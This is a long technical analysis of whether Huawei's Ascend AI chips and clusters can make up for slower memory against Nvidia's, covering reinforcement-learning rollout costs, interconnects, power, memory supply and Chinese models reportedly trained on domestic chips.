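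Frontier training runs have grown since then. A run of 10^27 FLOP is about 50 times as large as GPT-4's, and finishing it in 100 days would take about 420,000 910Cs or just over a million A100s. The difficulty is mostly finding enough chips, because a larger run doesn't by itself need more bytes per operation. But it does divide each batch among more chips. With 420,000 chips, a batch of 60 million tokens leaves only about 140 tokens per chip.

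Labs deal with this by dividing each copy of the model among many chips. Each chip then reads only its own part of the weights but uses it for all the tokens that copy processes. If 64 chips share a copy, it handles about 9,000 tokens at a time, which is enough to keep memory bandwidth from limiting a 910C, even with a model like DeepSeek V3. But the chips also have to exchange far more data, so at this scale the network is likely to become a problem before memory bandwidth does.

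Training methods have changed too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (RL) on GPT-4 mainly to make its answers more helpful, and those answers were short. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, labs have used RL to train models to reason at length, so the models' attempts at each problem are far longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months got its improvements only from RL and other training after pretraining. The A100 precedent is therefore weak evidence on whether slow memory is good enough for this kind of training.

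### Why decode waits for memory

Because decode produces one token at a time for each answer, B in the formula is the number of answers the chip generates in parallel. With a single answer, the intensity is about 1 and a 910C uses less than half a per cent of its arithmetic speed. In principle, generating 240 answers at once would use all of that speed, at least for a model without experts.

The stored context, called the KV cache, limits how much it helps to generate many answers together. The answers can share the weights, but each has its own cache. Comparing a new token with thousands of stored ones takes about one operation per byte read, and this ratio stays the same as answers are added because the arithmetic and the data grow in proportion. Designers can raise the ratio somewhat by letting several parts of the model share a cache, but it remains far below the number of operations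 any current chip can perform in the time it takes to read a byte.

How To Scale Your Model calculates the effect for Llama 2-13B, an older model from Meta, on eight of Google's chips. Generating 16 answers at once instead of one raises the theoretical output from about 200 tokens a second to 790. Increasing the number to 240 would raise the output only to 960 and would need 1.6 TB of memory, while the eight chips together have 128 GB. With caches a fifth as large, the output at 240 answers would be about 4,500 tokens a second. Later models use smaller caches, but people also run them with much longer contexts, which makes the caches grow again.

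### How much of RL is generation

Teams that timed RL runs in 2025 and 2026 found that generation took between half and nearly all of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured generation at 91 per cent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a coding model, with attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. The share passed 95 per cent when attempts could run to 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70 per cent for 16,000-token attempts. On a task where another model graded the answers, *RollPacker* (2025) found that generation took 71 per cent of the time, grading 7 per cent and updating the weights 22 per cent.

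The lowest figures come from smaller models and shorter answers. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half the time for a model with 1.5 billion weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026), a survey written partly by Huawei employees, reports 49 per cent in the group's own tests and 58 per cent when the answers contained longer reasoning. Attempts at frontier labs are probably longer. The coding company Cursor says its attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training on the hardest tasks a model like o3 could do would take more than a million tokens per attempt.

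Chips spend some of this time waiting rather than reading memory. In ordinary RL, the next update can't start until the longest attempt in the batch ends, and *History Rhymes* found that in one step the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76 per cent of the generation phase. Faster memory would still shorten some of that delay. Near the end only a few long attempts remain, so the chips fetch weights for a handful of tokens at a time and the intensity is very low.

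Labs already reduce the problem by generating many attempts together, about 8,000 per step for a typical model with 32 billion weights, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025). Each weight the chips fetch is then used for many attempts, but this doesn't reduce the time spent reading caches. In speculative decoding, a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, so it does more arithmetic per byte fetched. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that avoid the idle time by generating new attempts while separate chips update the weights. The model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself, which can make training less effective.

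### How much of training is RL

The labs publish very little about this, and estimates go out of date quickly. Patel and Kourabi wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) that labs generally used little compute for RL compared with pretraining. Cursor has since used more compute on the later training of its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model, according to its *Introducing Composer 1.5*. For Composer 2.5, built on an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85 per cent of the total compute. That figure includes some training other than RL.

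Cursor started from models that were probably much smaller than the largest American ones, so RL may take a smaller share at the frontier. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI calls the public data on RL scaling thin and thinks the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published curves of how well their models predict text after pretraining, but these don't settle the question because that measure doesn't depend on RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

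RL also takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while they generate output. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for RL, although their appendix uses 1 to 10 per cent for RL. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, an RL stage with as many operations as pretraining would take twice as long on the same chips. At the midpoint of the appendix's range, it would take four to five times as long. A lab could therefore report that RL was a minor part of its training compute even if its chips spent half their time on it.

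### A worked example

Consider a model with 700 billion weights, about the size of DeepSeek V3, stored in 8-bit numbers so that they take up 700 GB. Suppose a lab runs it on 64 chips and generates 512 attempts of 100,000 tokens each. At 100 kB per token, an attempt's cache grows from nothing to 10 GB and averages 5 GB. To produce one token for every attempt, the chips must read:

700 GB of weights + 512 × 5 GB of caches = about 3.3 TB

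At 3.2 TB/s each, the 64 chips together read 205 TB/s, so a step takes 16 milliseconds and 100,000 steps take nearly 27 minutes. A 910C would need less than a millisecond per step for the multiplications by the weights, so its logic is idle most of the time. Almost four-fifths of the data comes from the caches, so an even larger batch would not help much.

In the second row of the table, each attempt is a million tokens long. Its cache grows to 100 GB, so only 64 caches fit on chips with 128 GB of memory.

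| Attempts | 3.2 TB/s (910C) | 8 TB/s (B300) | 22 TB/s (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 of 100,000 tokens | 27 minutes | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 64 of 1 million tokens | 5.3 hours | 2.1 hours | 46 minutes |

These are minimum times, and delays in the links between chips would add to all of them. The comparison also slightly understates the performance of Nvidia's chips, which have enough memory to hold more attempts at once. Long attempts cost more and delay learning. If each round of million-token attempts takes five hours, a lab can do fewer than five rounds a day. Buying more chips lets it run more attempts per round but doesn't necessarily make any of them finish sooner.

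### What the gap costs in each kind of training

The next table gives the number of Huawei chips that would match one B300 on paper, before any losses from connecting them. It compares arithmetic speeds for pretraining (16-bit for the 910C, 8-bit for the other chips) and memory bandwidths for generation. The RL row assumes that a B300 would spend 70 per cent of its time generating and the rest on arithmetic.

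| Work | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Generation (decode) | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| RL | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5 |

The 910C and 950DT come closest to the B300 in the work that depends most on memory, and fall further behind in pretraining because they lag more in arithmetic than in memory. Even if the B300 used 16-bit numbers in pretraining, as the 910C does, it would equal 3.2 910C chips. Dwarkesh Patel was therefore right that memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck in running a model, and increasingly right about RL, but wrong about pretraining. The gap in arithmetic will probably also grow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip next year to do about 17.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's, while Rubin has 5.5 times the memory bandwidth of the 950DT.

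If the same Huawei chips had the B300's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, pretraining would speed up very little. But RL takes about 40 per cent longer on the 910C than it would with that bandwidth, a third longer on the 950DT and more than twice as long on the 950PR. For a lab that would split its time on B300s equally between pretraining and RL, the slower memory adds about 12 per cent to total training time on 910Cs, 10 per cent on 950DTs and 40 per cent on 950PRs. The slowdowns would be larger relative to Rubin's memory, since generation alone takes seven times as long on a 910C and 14 times as long on a 950PR.

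A lab with both versions of the 950 can avoid much of this slowdown by generating attempts on the 950DT and using the 950PR for pretraining and weight updates. But the HBM shortage limits how many 950DTs Huawei can make, and they are also its best chips for serving users.

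## Testing whether more chips can make up for slower ones

Huang's answer to slow memory was to join more chips together, which works in principle. When chips share a model, their memory bandwidths, arithmetic speeds and memory capacities add up. Seven of Huawei's 910Cs can together read 22.4 TB/s, slightly more than one Nvidia Rubin. Huang told Patel that AI is "a parallel computing problem", and Huawei agrees. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, accepts that a single Ascend lags behind Nvidia's chips but is confident that large groups of them can compete, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*.

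### What the chips have to send one another

Labs divide a model's work among chips in several ways and usually combine them. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix among chips. Each chip multiplies the same tokens by its piece, and the chips must add up their partial results in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, so each chip passes on only the output of its last layer. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to learn from, and the groups exchange only their corrections to the weights. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. For long texts, labs also use sequence parallelism, which divides the text among chips.

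These methods generate very different amounts of traffic. In *UB-Mesh*, Huawei engineers Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out each method's share of the traffic when training one of the company's mixture-of-experts models, which has two trillion weights.

| Form of parallelism | What the chips exchange | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results, in every layer | 53% |
| Sequence | Results for other parts of the text | 44% |
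| Expert | Tokens and the experts' outputs | 1.5% |
| Data | Corrections to the weights | 1.3% |
| Pipeline | Output of each block of layers | 0.1% |

Tensor parallelism usually involves only 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Most of the data therefore travels a short distance, and a large cluster can use slower links between distant chips. This supports Huang's case, but the share of data that stays local depends on the model. A model with hundreds of small experts sends its tokens to many more chips, some of them far away.

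### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's NVL72

The table compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with the Blackwell version of Nvidia's NVL72 to show what joining chips can achieve. The power figures combine two sources. *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* (heise online) gives an estimate of 560 kW for Huawei's system, and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts that system's power draw at 4.1 times that of Nvidia's.

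| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Link bandwidth per chip, each way (TB/s) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 | 5.3 |
| Power (kW) | 560 | 137 | 4.1 |

Huawei's system has more than twice the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, so Huang is right that a company can overcome slow memory this way. Huawei's chips also have more link bandwidth for each operation they can do. A 910C has less than half the link bandwidth of a Blackwell chip, but less than a third of the arithmetic speed.

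CloudMatrix's lead is narrower in other respects. Blackwell runs twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which takes an NVL72 to about 360 PFLOP/s, while the 910C has no native support for that format. The next version of Nvidia's rack, with 72 Rubins, has 1,584 TB/s of memory bandwidth, nearly 30 per cent more than CloudMatrix.

Four of the 16 racks in Huawei's machine contain only network switches, and the system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia uses copper inside its rack, which is cheaper and more reliable but carries fast signals only about a metre. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022, then dropped it because, according to Patel and colleagues, it cost too much, drew too much power and was unreliable.

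In return, Huawei gets a non-blocking network, in which all 384 chips can send data at full speed at once. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within one server. They used this network to run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, with one expert on each of 320 dies, so each die had few weights to read at each step.

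Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second in this test, with users waiting less than 50 milliseconds for each token. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 per chip on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The comparison slightly favors Huawei, which ran a controlled test while DeepSeek was serving real users. Zuo and most of the other researchers work for Huawei. But the result suggests that a well-connected 910C can generate text about as fast as a Hopper chip, as expected from its memory bandwidth. When the researchers limited the wait to 15 milliseconds, each chip's output fell to 538 tokens a second.

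Software can matter as much as the links. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack generated nearly five times as many tokens with one program as with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so customers without help from Huawei's engineers may get considerably less performance from CloudMatrix than Zuo and colleagues did.

### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. A full system has 160 cabinets and takes up about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. On paper, it can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as 23 Blackwell NVL72 systems and has as much memory bandwidth as 57 of them.

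Liao and colleagues estimate that a non-blocking network for that many chips would make up 67 per cent of the system's cost. Their alternative, UB-Mesh, wires neighbouring chips directly to one another and cuts the network's share to 20 per cent. It joins 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, then connects eight pods through switches. The design needs 98 per cent fewer large switches and 93 per cent fewer optical modules. Any chip can still reach any other, but traffic between distant chips passes through shared links, which can become congested.

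Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of link bandwidth per chip, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 TB/s in each direction. That is slightly more than Blackwell's 0.9 TB/s, but the two numbers measure different things. Nvidia's chips can all send 0.9 TB/s to any others in the rack at the same time. Huawei's figure is how much each chip can put into the network, and part of that capacity leads only to its neighbours. To judge the whole system, a buyer would need its bisection bandwidth (the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other), which Huawei doesn't publish.

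In the UB-Mesh design, each chip has 72 lanes, and by default 16 of them lead out of the rack. If the Atlas 950 divides its lanes the same way, each chip could send about 0.22 TB/s beyond its own rack. That is a quarter of what a Blackwell chip can send within an NVL72, but about twice the 0.1 TB/s that a Blackwell chip can send to other racks.

In simulations of 8,192 chips, Huawei's UB-Mesh network design trained models within 7 per cent of the speed of a non-blocking network. Doubling the links between racks sped up training on long texts by less than 2 per cent. Huawei calibrated the simulator against prototype hardware, but it was predicting the performance of its own design, and real training jobs may distribute their traffic less neatly.

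Adding more chips also does little to shorten the time each message takes. Suppose a model has 60 layers and its chips must exchange data twice per layer to produce each token. At 3 microseconds per exchange, the delay advertised for the Atlas 950, the 120 exchanges take 0.36 milliseconds. A CloudMatrix takes about 0.57 milliseconds to read 700 GB of weights. The larger Atlas 950 could read them in about 0.02 milliseconds, but the messages would still take 0.36 milliseconds. The extra chips are therefore more useful for holding and reading the caches of many answers at once than for finishing one answer sooner.

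### Whether the SuperPoD has shipped

Huawei planned to release the Atlas 950 SuperPoD commercially in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*. The machine it exhibited in Shanghai in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the 8,192 maximum, according to 陶's *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT168. Huawei Cloud has rented out Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers since 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Systems built on the 950 are therefore in commercial use, but this doesn't show that any customer has all 8,192 chips working as one machine.

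CloudMatrix is much better established. 陶 reported more than 750 in commercial use in the summer. The more than 1,000 supernodes that Huawei reported in September were based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, they would nearly be enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days if one lab had them all.

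Other Chinese companies are building large systems. Sugon exhibited a cluster of 100,000 AI cards in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

### More chips mean more failures

A cluster with five times as many chips will break down more often, even if each chip is just as reliable. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 Nvidia chips, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. At the same rate per chip, the 330,000 Ascend 950s needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP would have a fault every nine minutes. The 66,000 B300s that could do the same work would have one every 45 minutes.

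Huawei's designers have tried to reduce the number of faults and the time lost to each one. UB-Mesh relies mostly on short copper cables, which fail less often than optical ones, and every rack has a spare chip that can replace any of the other 64. Liao and colleagues estimate that the network in an 8,192-chip system would fail once every 98.5 hours, compared with 13.8 hours for a conventional design. They also describe software that finds a fault within ten minutes and moves the work elsewhere within another three.

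A run on 330,000 chips would need about 40 such systems, so the network would fail somewhere every two and a half hours. If each failure stopped the whole run for 13 minutes, the lab would lose about 8 per cent of its time, compared with nearly 40 per cent on the conventional network. Chip faults and any work the lab had to repeat would add to both figures. But a lab can often keep most of the cluster running while it repairs one part. On these estimates, failures are a serious but manageable engineering problem for Huawei's approach.

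Better optics should help as well. Huawei (2026) announced in September that its 4,096-chip Atlas 960E will use 5,500 optical units built close to the chips instead of 48,000 conventional modules. Huawei expects the change to save more than 550 kW and double the time between faults.

### How much electricity the extra chips need

Huang's claim about energy is easier to test. A system of 384 910C chips draws 560 kW, or about 1.5 kW per chip, including switches and other equipment. The 420,000 chips needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would draw about 610 MW before cooling. Blackwell racks would need about 250 MW for the same run with 16-bit numbers, or 125 MW with 8-bit ones. Huawei's chips would therefore need an extra 360 to 490 MW.

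That is as much power as a large power station produces, but very little by Chinese standards. Since 2011, China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid, according to Patel and colleagues. That is roughly 1,200 GW, or around 85 GW a year, so China adds 490 MW about every two days. Wind and solar plants run well below their full capacity much of the time, so supplying the cluster might take a week or two of new construction. A lab would still need a site with a big enough grid connection.

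The electricity is cheap compared with the chips, though Huang's description of it as free isn't literally true. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power for the 100-day run would cost $70 million to $95 million. If a 910C costs $20,000, which is Epoch AI's guess for the 950DT, 420,000 of them would cost $8.4 billion.

Huang is therefore right that China can power inefficient chips. The empty data centres he cites are less useful to his argument, because filling one gigawatt of them would take nearly 700,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 430,000 this year. Even if every Ascend chip Huawei makes in 2026 used as much power per unit of computation as the 910C, together they would draw only about 1.6 GW.

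### Joining chips uses more of the scarce memory

The main objection to Huang's argument is that every additional chip needs its own memory. Each of the 910C's HBM2E stacks moves 0.4 TB/s, so matching the memory bandwidth of one Rubin takes 55 HBM2E stacks, while the Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4. Huang's proposal to make up for slow memory by networking more chips together therefore makes a memory shortage worse.

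The 420,000 910Cs in the example contain 3.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, about a quarter of the 13 million that China had stockpiled. The same run on B300s would use between 0.5 and 1.1 million stacks. China could build one such 910C cluster, or two or three if it put most of its memory into them. It could not do this every year from the stockpile, which is running out.

Networking chips together doesn't increase the country's total memory bandwidth. If Huawei had built all 13 million stacks into working chips, their combined bandwidth would be 5.2 million TB/s, the same as 650,000 B300s. That is 11 per cent of the number of chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Better links can concentrate this bandwidth on one model, but that leaves less for other users.

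Counting stacks makes the comparison look somewhat worse for Huawei than it is, because newer stacks hold more data. CloudMatrix has 5.3 times as many stacks as an NVL72 but 3.6 times as many gigabytes, and the extra capacity lets it store more caches. Huawei's newer chips also use their memory better than the 910C. If the 950DT has four stacks, as its specifications suggest, two of them would match a B300 with the same number of stacks. Matching Rubin's eight stacks would still take 22 stacks' worth of 950DTs. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than the chips Nvidia makes in 2026, but expects Nvidia to have almost three times as much by 2028.

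### Ways to get by with less HBM

Huawei's 950PR already gets around the HBM shortage, probably by using a cheaper memory. If Huawei makes the 750,000 that Epoch AI expects this year, they will add about 1.2 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, nearly half of what its HBM chips provide. Nvidia's 2026 production would then have about 12 times the total bandwidth of Huawei's, or somewhat more because some of Nvidia's chips are Rubins. That gap is half as wide as the gap in arithmetic.

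In their September 2025 report on Huawei's production, Patel and colleagues called this kind of memory unsuitable for leading models that use modern RL, or for serving on a large scale. That seems too strong as a general rule. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same specifications as the 950PR, and Epoch AI would not be surprised if American labs used it to process prompts. But such chips are slow at generating text. A 950PR takes 80 milliseconds to read all of its memory, so it can give each user only about 12 tokens a second. To reach 50 tokens a second, it could read only 32 GB at each step, so a lab would have to spread the model and its caches over four times as many chips. Huawei doesn't seem to regard this as a long-term solution, since its published plans for later Ascends call for much faster memory.

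Model designers can also reduce the amount of data that chips have to read. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache by up to 93 per cent. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data again, and Zuo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate on the 910C with 8-bit integers as on DeepSeek's own service. These methods make Huawei's chips considerably more useful but, like other algorithmic improvements, they do the same for Nvidia's.

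The third option is to split the work of serving users, using 950PRs for prefill and saving the scarce HBM for decode. Zuo and colleagues divided CloudMatrix's chips into a prefill group and a decode group. The prefill chips send each prompt's cache to the decode chips only once, so the link between the groups can be fairly slow.

How much HBM this saves depends on the length of the answers. In Huawei's tests, a 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second and generated 1,943 tokens a second. A request with a 4,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 0.6 seconds of one chip's time for prefill and 0.5 seconds for decode, so chips without HBM could do the prefill, which is slightly more than half the work. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens in reply to the same prompt, prefill takes about a tenth of the time. The saving is greatest for programs that read long documents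 and write little, and smallest for long reasoning and RL.

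## Checking the claim against models trained on Chinese chips

Several Chinese companies have pretrained large models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and some have published how they did it. Their accounts let us check the earlier calculations, including the assumption that training runs on Ascends reach 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed. But companies use "trained on Chinese chips" to mean anything from fine-tuning an existing model to training one from scratch.

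### What to ask of an announcement

Six questions settle most of what an announcement is worth.

1. Which stage ran on Chinese chips? Pretraining is usually the most demanding. On 17 June 2026 Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote that Chinese chips were in wide use for running models, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on them.

2. How many chips did the lab use, and of which kind? Huawei calls its processors NPUs. A 910C has two logic dies, which software can treat as two devices, so a count of "NPUs" or "cards" may be twice the number of finished chips.

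3. How long did the run last?

4. What utilisation did the chips achieve, and does the figure include time lost to breakdowns?

5. How many weights does the model use for each token, and how many tokens did it learn from? The total number of weights, which usually makes the headline, is a poor guide to compute in a mixture-of-experts model.

6. Who confirms it? Outsiders can download an open model and test its abilities, but the weights don't reveal which chips produced them.

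The answers to the fifth question are enough for a rough estimate:

training compute (FLOP) = 6 × active weights × training tokens

Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about four more operations when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights. The formula leaves out attention, so it somewhat underestimates the computation, particularly for long texts.

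### Huawei's own models in 2025

In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), published in April of that year, Huawei's Pangu team describes a model with 135 billion weights that uses all of them for every token. The team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion = 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about half of what the leaked accounts imply for GPT-4. The team reports utilisation of more than 50 per cent, above the 35 per cent assumed so far. If the chips were 910Bs, which have one logic die and run at roughly half the speed of a 910C, the run would have taken about 11 weeks without interruptions.

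To reach that utilisation, the team had to reduce the time chips spent idle. With pipeline parallelism, each group of chips had to wait for the one before it. These waits would have wasted 30 per cent of the time, but finer scheduling cut the loss to 7 per cent.

A month later the same team published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), on a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights. The team first reached 18.9 per cent utilisation on about 4,000 chips, then 30 per cent on about 6,000 after reworking its software. Models of this kind are harder to train efficiently, partly because the other chips must wait for any chip with a heavily used expert. Before choosing the design, the team simulated about 10,000 possible models on the 910B. It found that arithmetic usually limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits running the model, as the roofline calculation predicts.

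The 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second. The model's layers are almost the same as DeepSeek V3's but about 7 per cent wider, so it probably uses just under 40 billion weights per token. At that speed, the chips would process 12.6 trillion tokens in a hundred days, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula, however, implies that those chips did useful arithmetic at only about 15 per cent of their peak speed, half of what Huawei reports. Much of the difference probably comes from attention, which the formula omits, and the 910B's exact peak speed is also uncertain. A utilisation figure calculated from tokens and weights therefore isn't directly comparable with a developer's published figure.

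### DeepSeek's failed run and the confusion over V4

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips after officials encouraged it to. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable and had slower links between chips and inferior software. None of these complaints is about memory. The account relies on unnamed people, but it describes the best-known failure to train a model on Chinese chips.

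It also came after both Pangu papers. Huawei's engineers had already trained two large models on the company's own hardware, but one of China's most capable labs still couldn't do the same with Huawei's help.

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) write in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters later reported Ascend chips had done some of the training, though Huawei did not specify which stage. They conclude that DeepSeek's Ascend chips could plausibly handle its users' requests and much of its post-training. They found no proof that V4 was pretrained on Huawei chips, and think DeepSeek still uses Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs.

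A different group then post-trained the finished model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the two events are easy to confuse. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen used at least 1,000 910Cs to adjust all 1.6 trillion weights of V4-Pro, the larger version. DeepSeek was not a partner. Feng's source was a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in the result.

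The post-training probably required little computation. A thousand 910Cs running for a week at 30 per cent utilisation would do 1.4 × 10^23 operations, about one-seventieth of the larger Pangu run. Memory capacity was not much of an obstacle either. Training commonly needs roughly 11 bytes per weight for the weights and the optimiser's records, so the model would take up about 17 TB of the cluster's 128 TB. The test is interesting mainly because post-training combines generating text with updating weights, which makes it harder to organise than running a model. In November, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described another post-training project on an Ascend SuperPoD, which included reinforcement learning for operations research (planning and scheduling problems).

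### Meituan's 50,000 accelerators

The largest cluster on record belongs to Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, the biggest Chinese model trained on local chips according to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's documentation, gives 1.6 trillion weights, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens:

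6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

If all 1.6 trillion weights had been active, training on the same data would have required 33 times as much compute. LongCat-2.0 is therefore frontier-sized only in its total number of weights, and its training run was slightly smaller than Huawei's the year before.

Meituan says the run took "millions of accelerator-days" but doesn't say how long it lasted. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports 50,000 cards and a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 35 trillion tokens would take about 35 days, or 1.75 million accelerator-days. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed a chip type and a utilisation and reached almost the same answer, 33 days and 1.7 million accelerator-days. The reported card count, speed and accelerator-days are at least consistent with one another, but they all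 come from Meituan.

Meituan didn't name the chip. 杨 mentions that its engineers worked on errors in HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips, which suggests they used Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan also said its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. That rules out a complete 910C, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that the chips were 910Bs or something similar. But xyzlabs says in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that most observers infer 910C-class hardware.

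Both inferences could be partly right. Meituan grouped its machines into superpods of up to 48, which would match Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system if each machine held eight 910Cs. Each 910C has two dies with 64 GB of memory each, so if Meituan was counting dies, its 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 finished chips.

The run's estimated efficiency depends on what the 50,000 chips were. Training on a trillion tokens a day takes 3.3 × 10^18 operations a second, which is 17 per cent of the peak speed of 50,000 910Bs or 910C dies, but only about 9 per cent of the peak speed of 50,000 complete 910Cs. The 17 per cent figure is more believable because it is close to the 15 per cent that the same formula gives for Pangu Ultra MoE, though Meituan's cluster was several times as large.

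Meituan also says in the documentation that it never had to roll training back to an earlier saved copy because the model had gone wrong. That would be impressive for a cluster of this size. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham call Meituan's account technically feasible, but note that nobody outside the company can verify that training ran this smoothly.

### ByteDance and China Telecom

The evidence for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is much thinner. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that ByteDance's research division confirmed that it had finished pretraining its open Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. The article describes this as experience for larger runs later, which suggests that it was fairly small. It doesn't name the chips or give their number or the length of training, so readers can learn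 little beyond which stage of training was reportedly done on domestic chips.

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, has been far more open. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by Hu, Yang, Wang and colleagues from China Telecom, Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology, describes a model with 285 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. They pretrained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs using MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training models. China Telecom released the model in late November as Xing4.1-Preview. Huawei has confirmed the number of chips and the framework, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), but its confirmation is hardly independent because it supplied the chips and co-wrote the paper. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom also streamed the monitoring screens of its Ascend training cluster live for three days, which is more than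 most labs have done.

Xing 4.1's training compute depends on how much text it was trained on. If it used 35 trillion tokens, as LongCat-2.0 did, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the cluster could complete in about three weeks at 30 per cent utilisation. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have required nearly 100 trillion tokens. The run was therefore almost certainly smaller than Pangu Ultra's or LongCat-2.0's, even though it used newer chips than Huawei probably used for Pangu Ultra.

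The team also timed the model on 1,024 chips with texts of about 262,000 tokens each. The fastest version processed a batch of 16 in 24.5 seconds, or about 170,000 tokens a second. By the formula, that is only 2 per cent of the chips' peak, but at this length most of the work goes into attention and choosing which earlier tokens to attend to. The result therefore doesn't show what utilisation would be in ordinary pretraining, where texts are far shorter.

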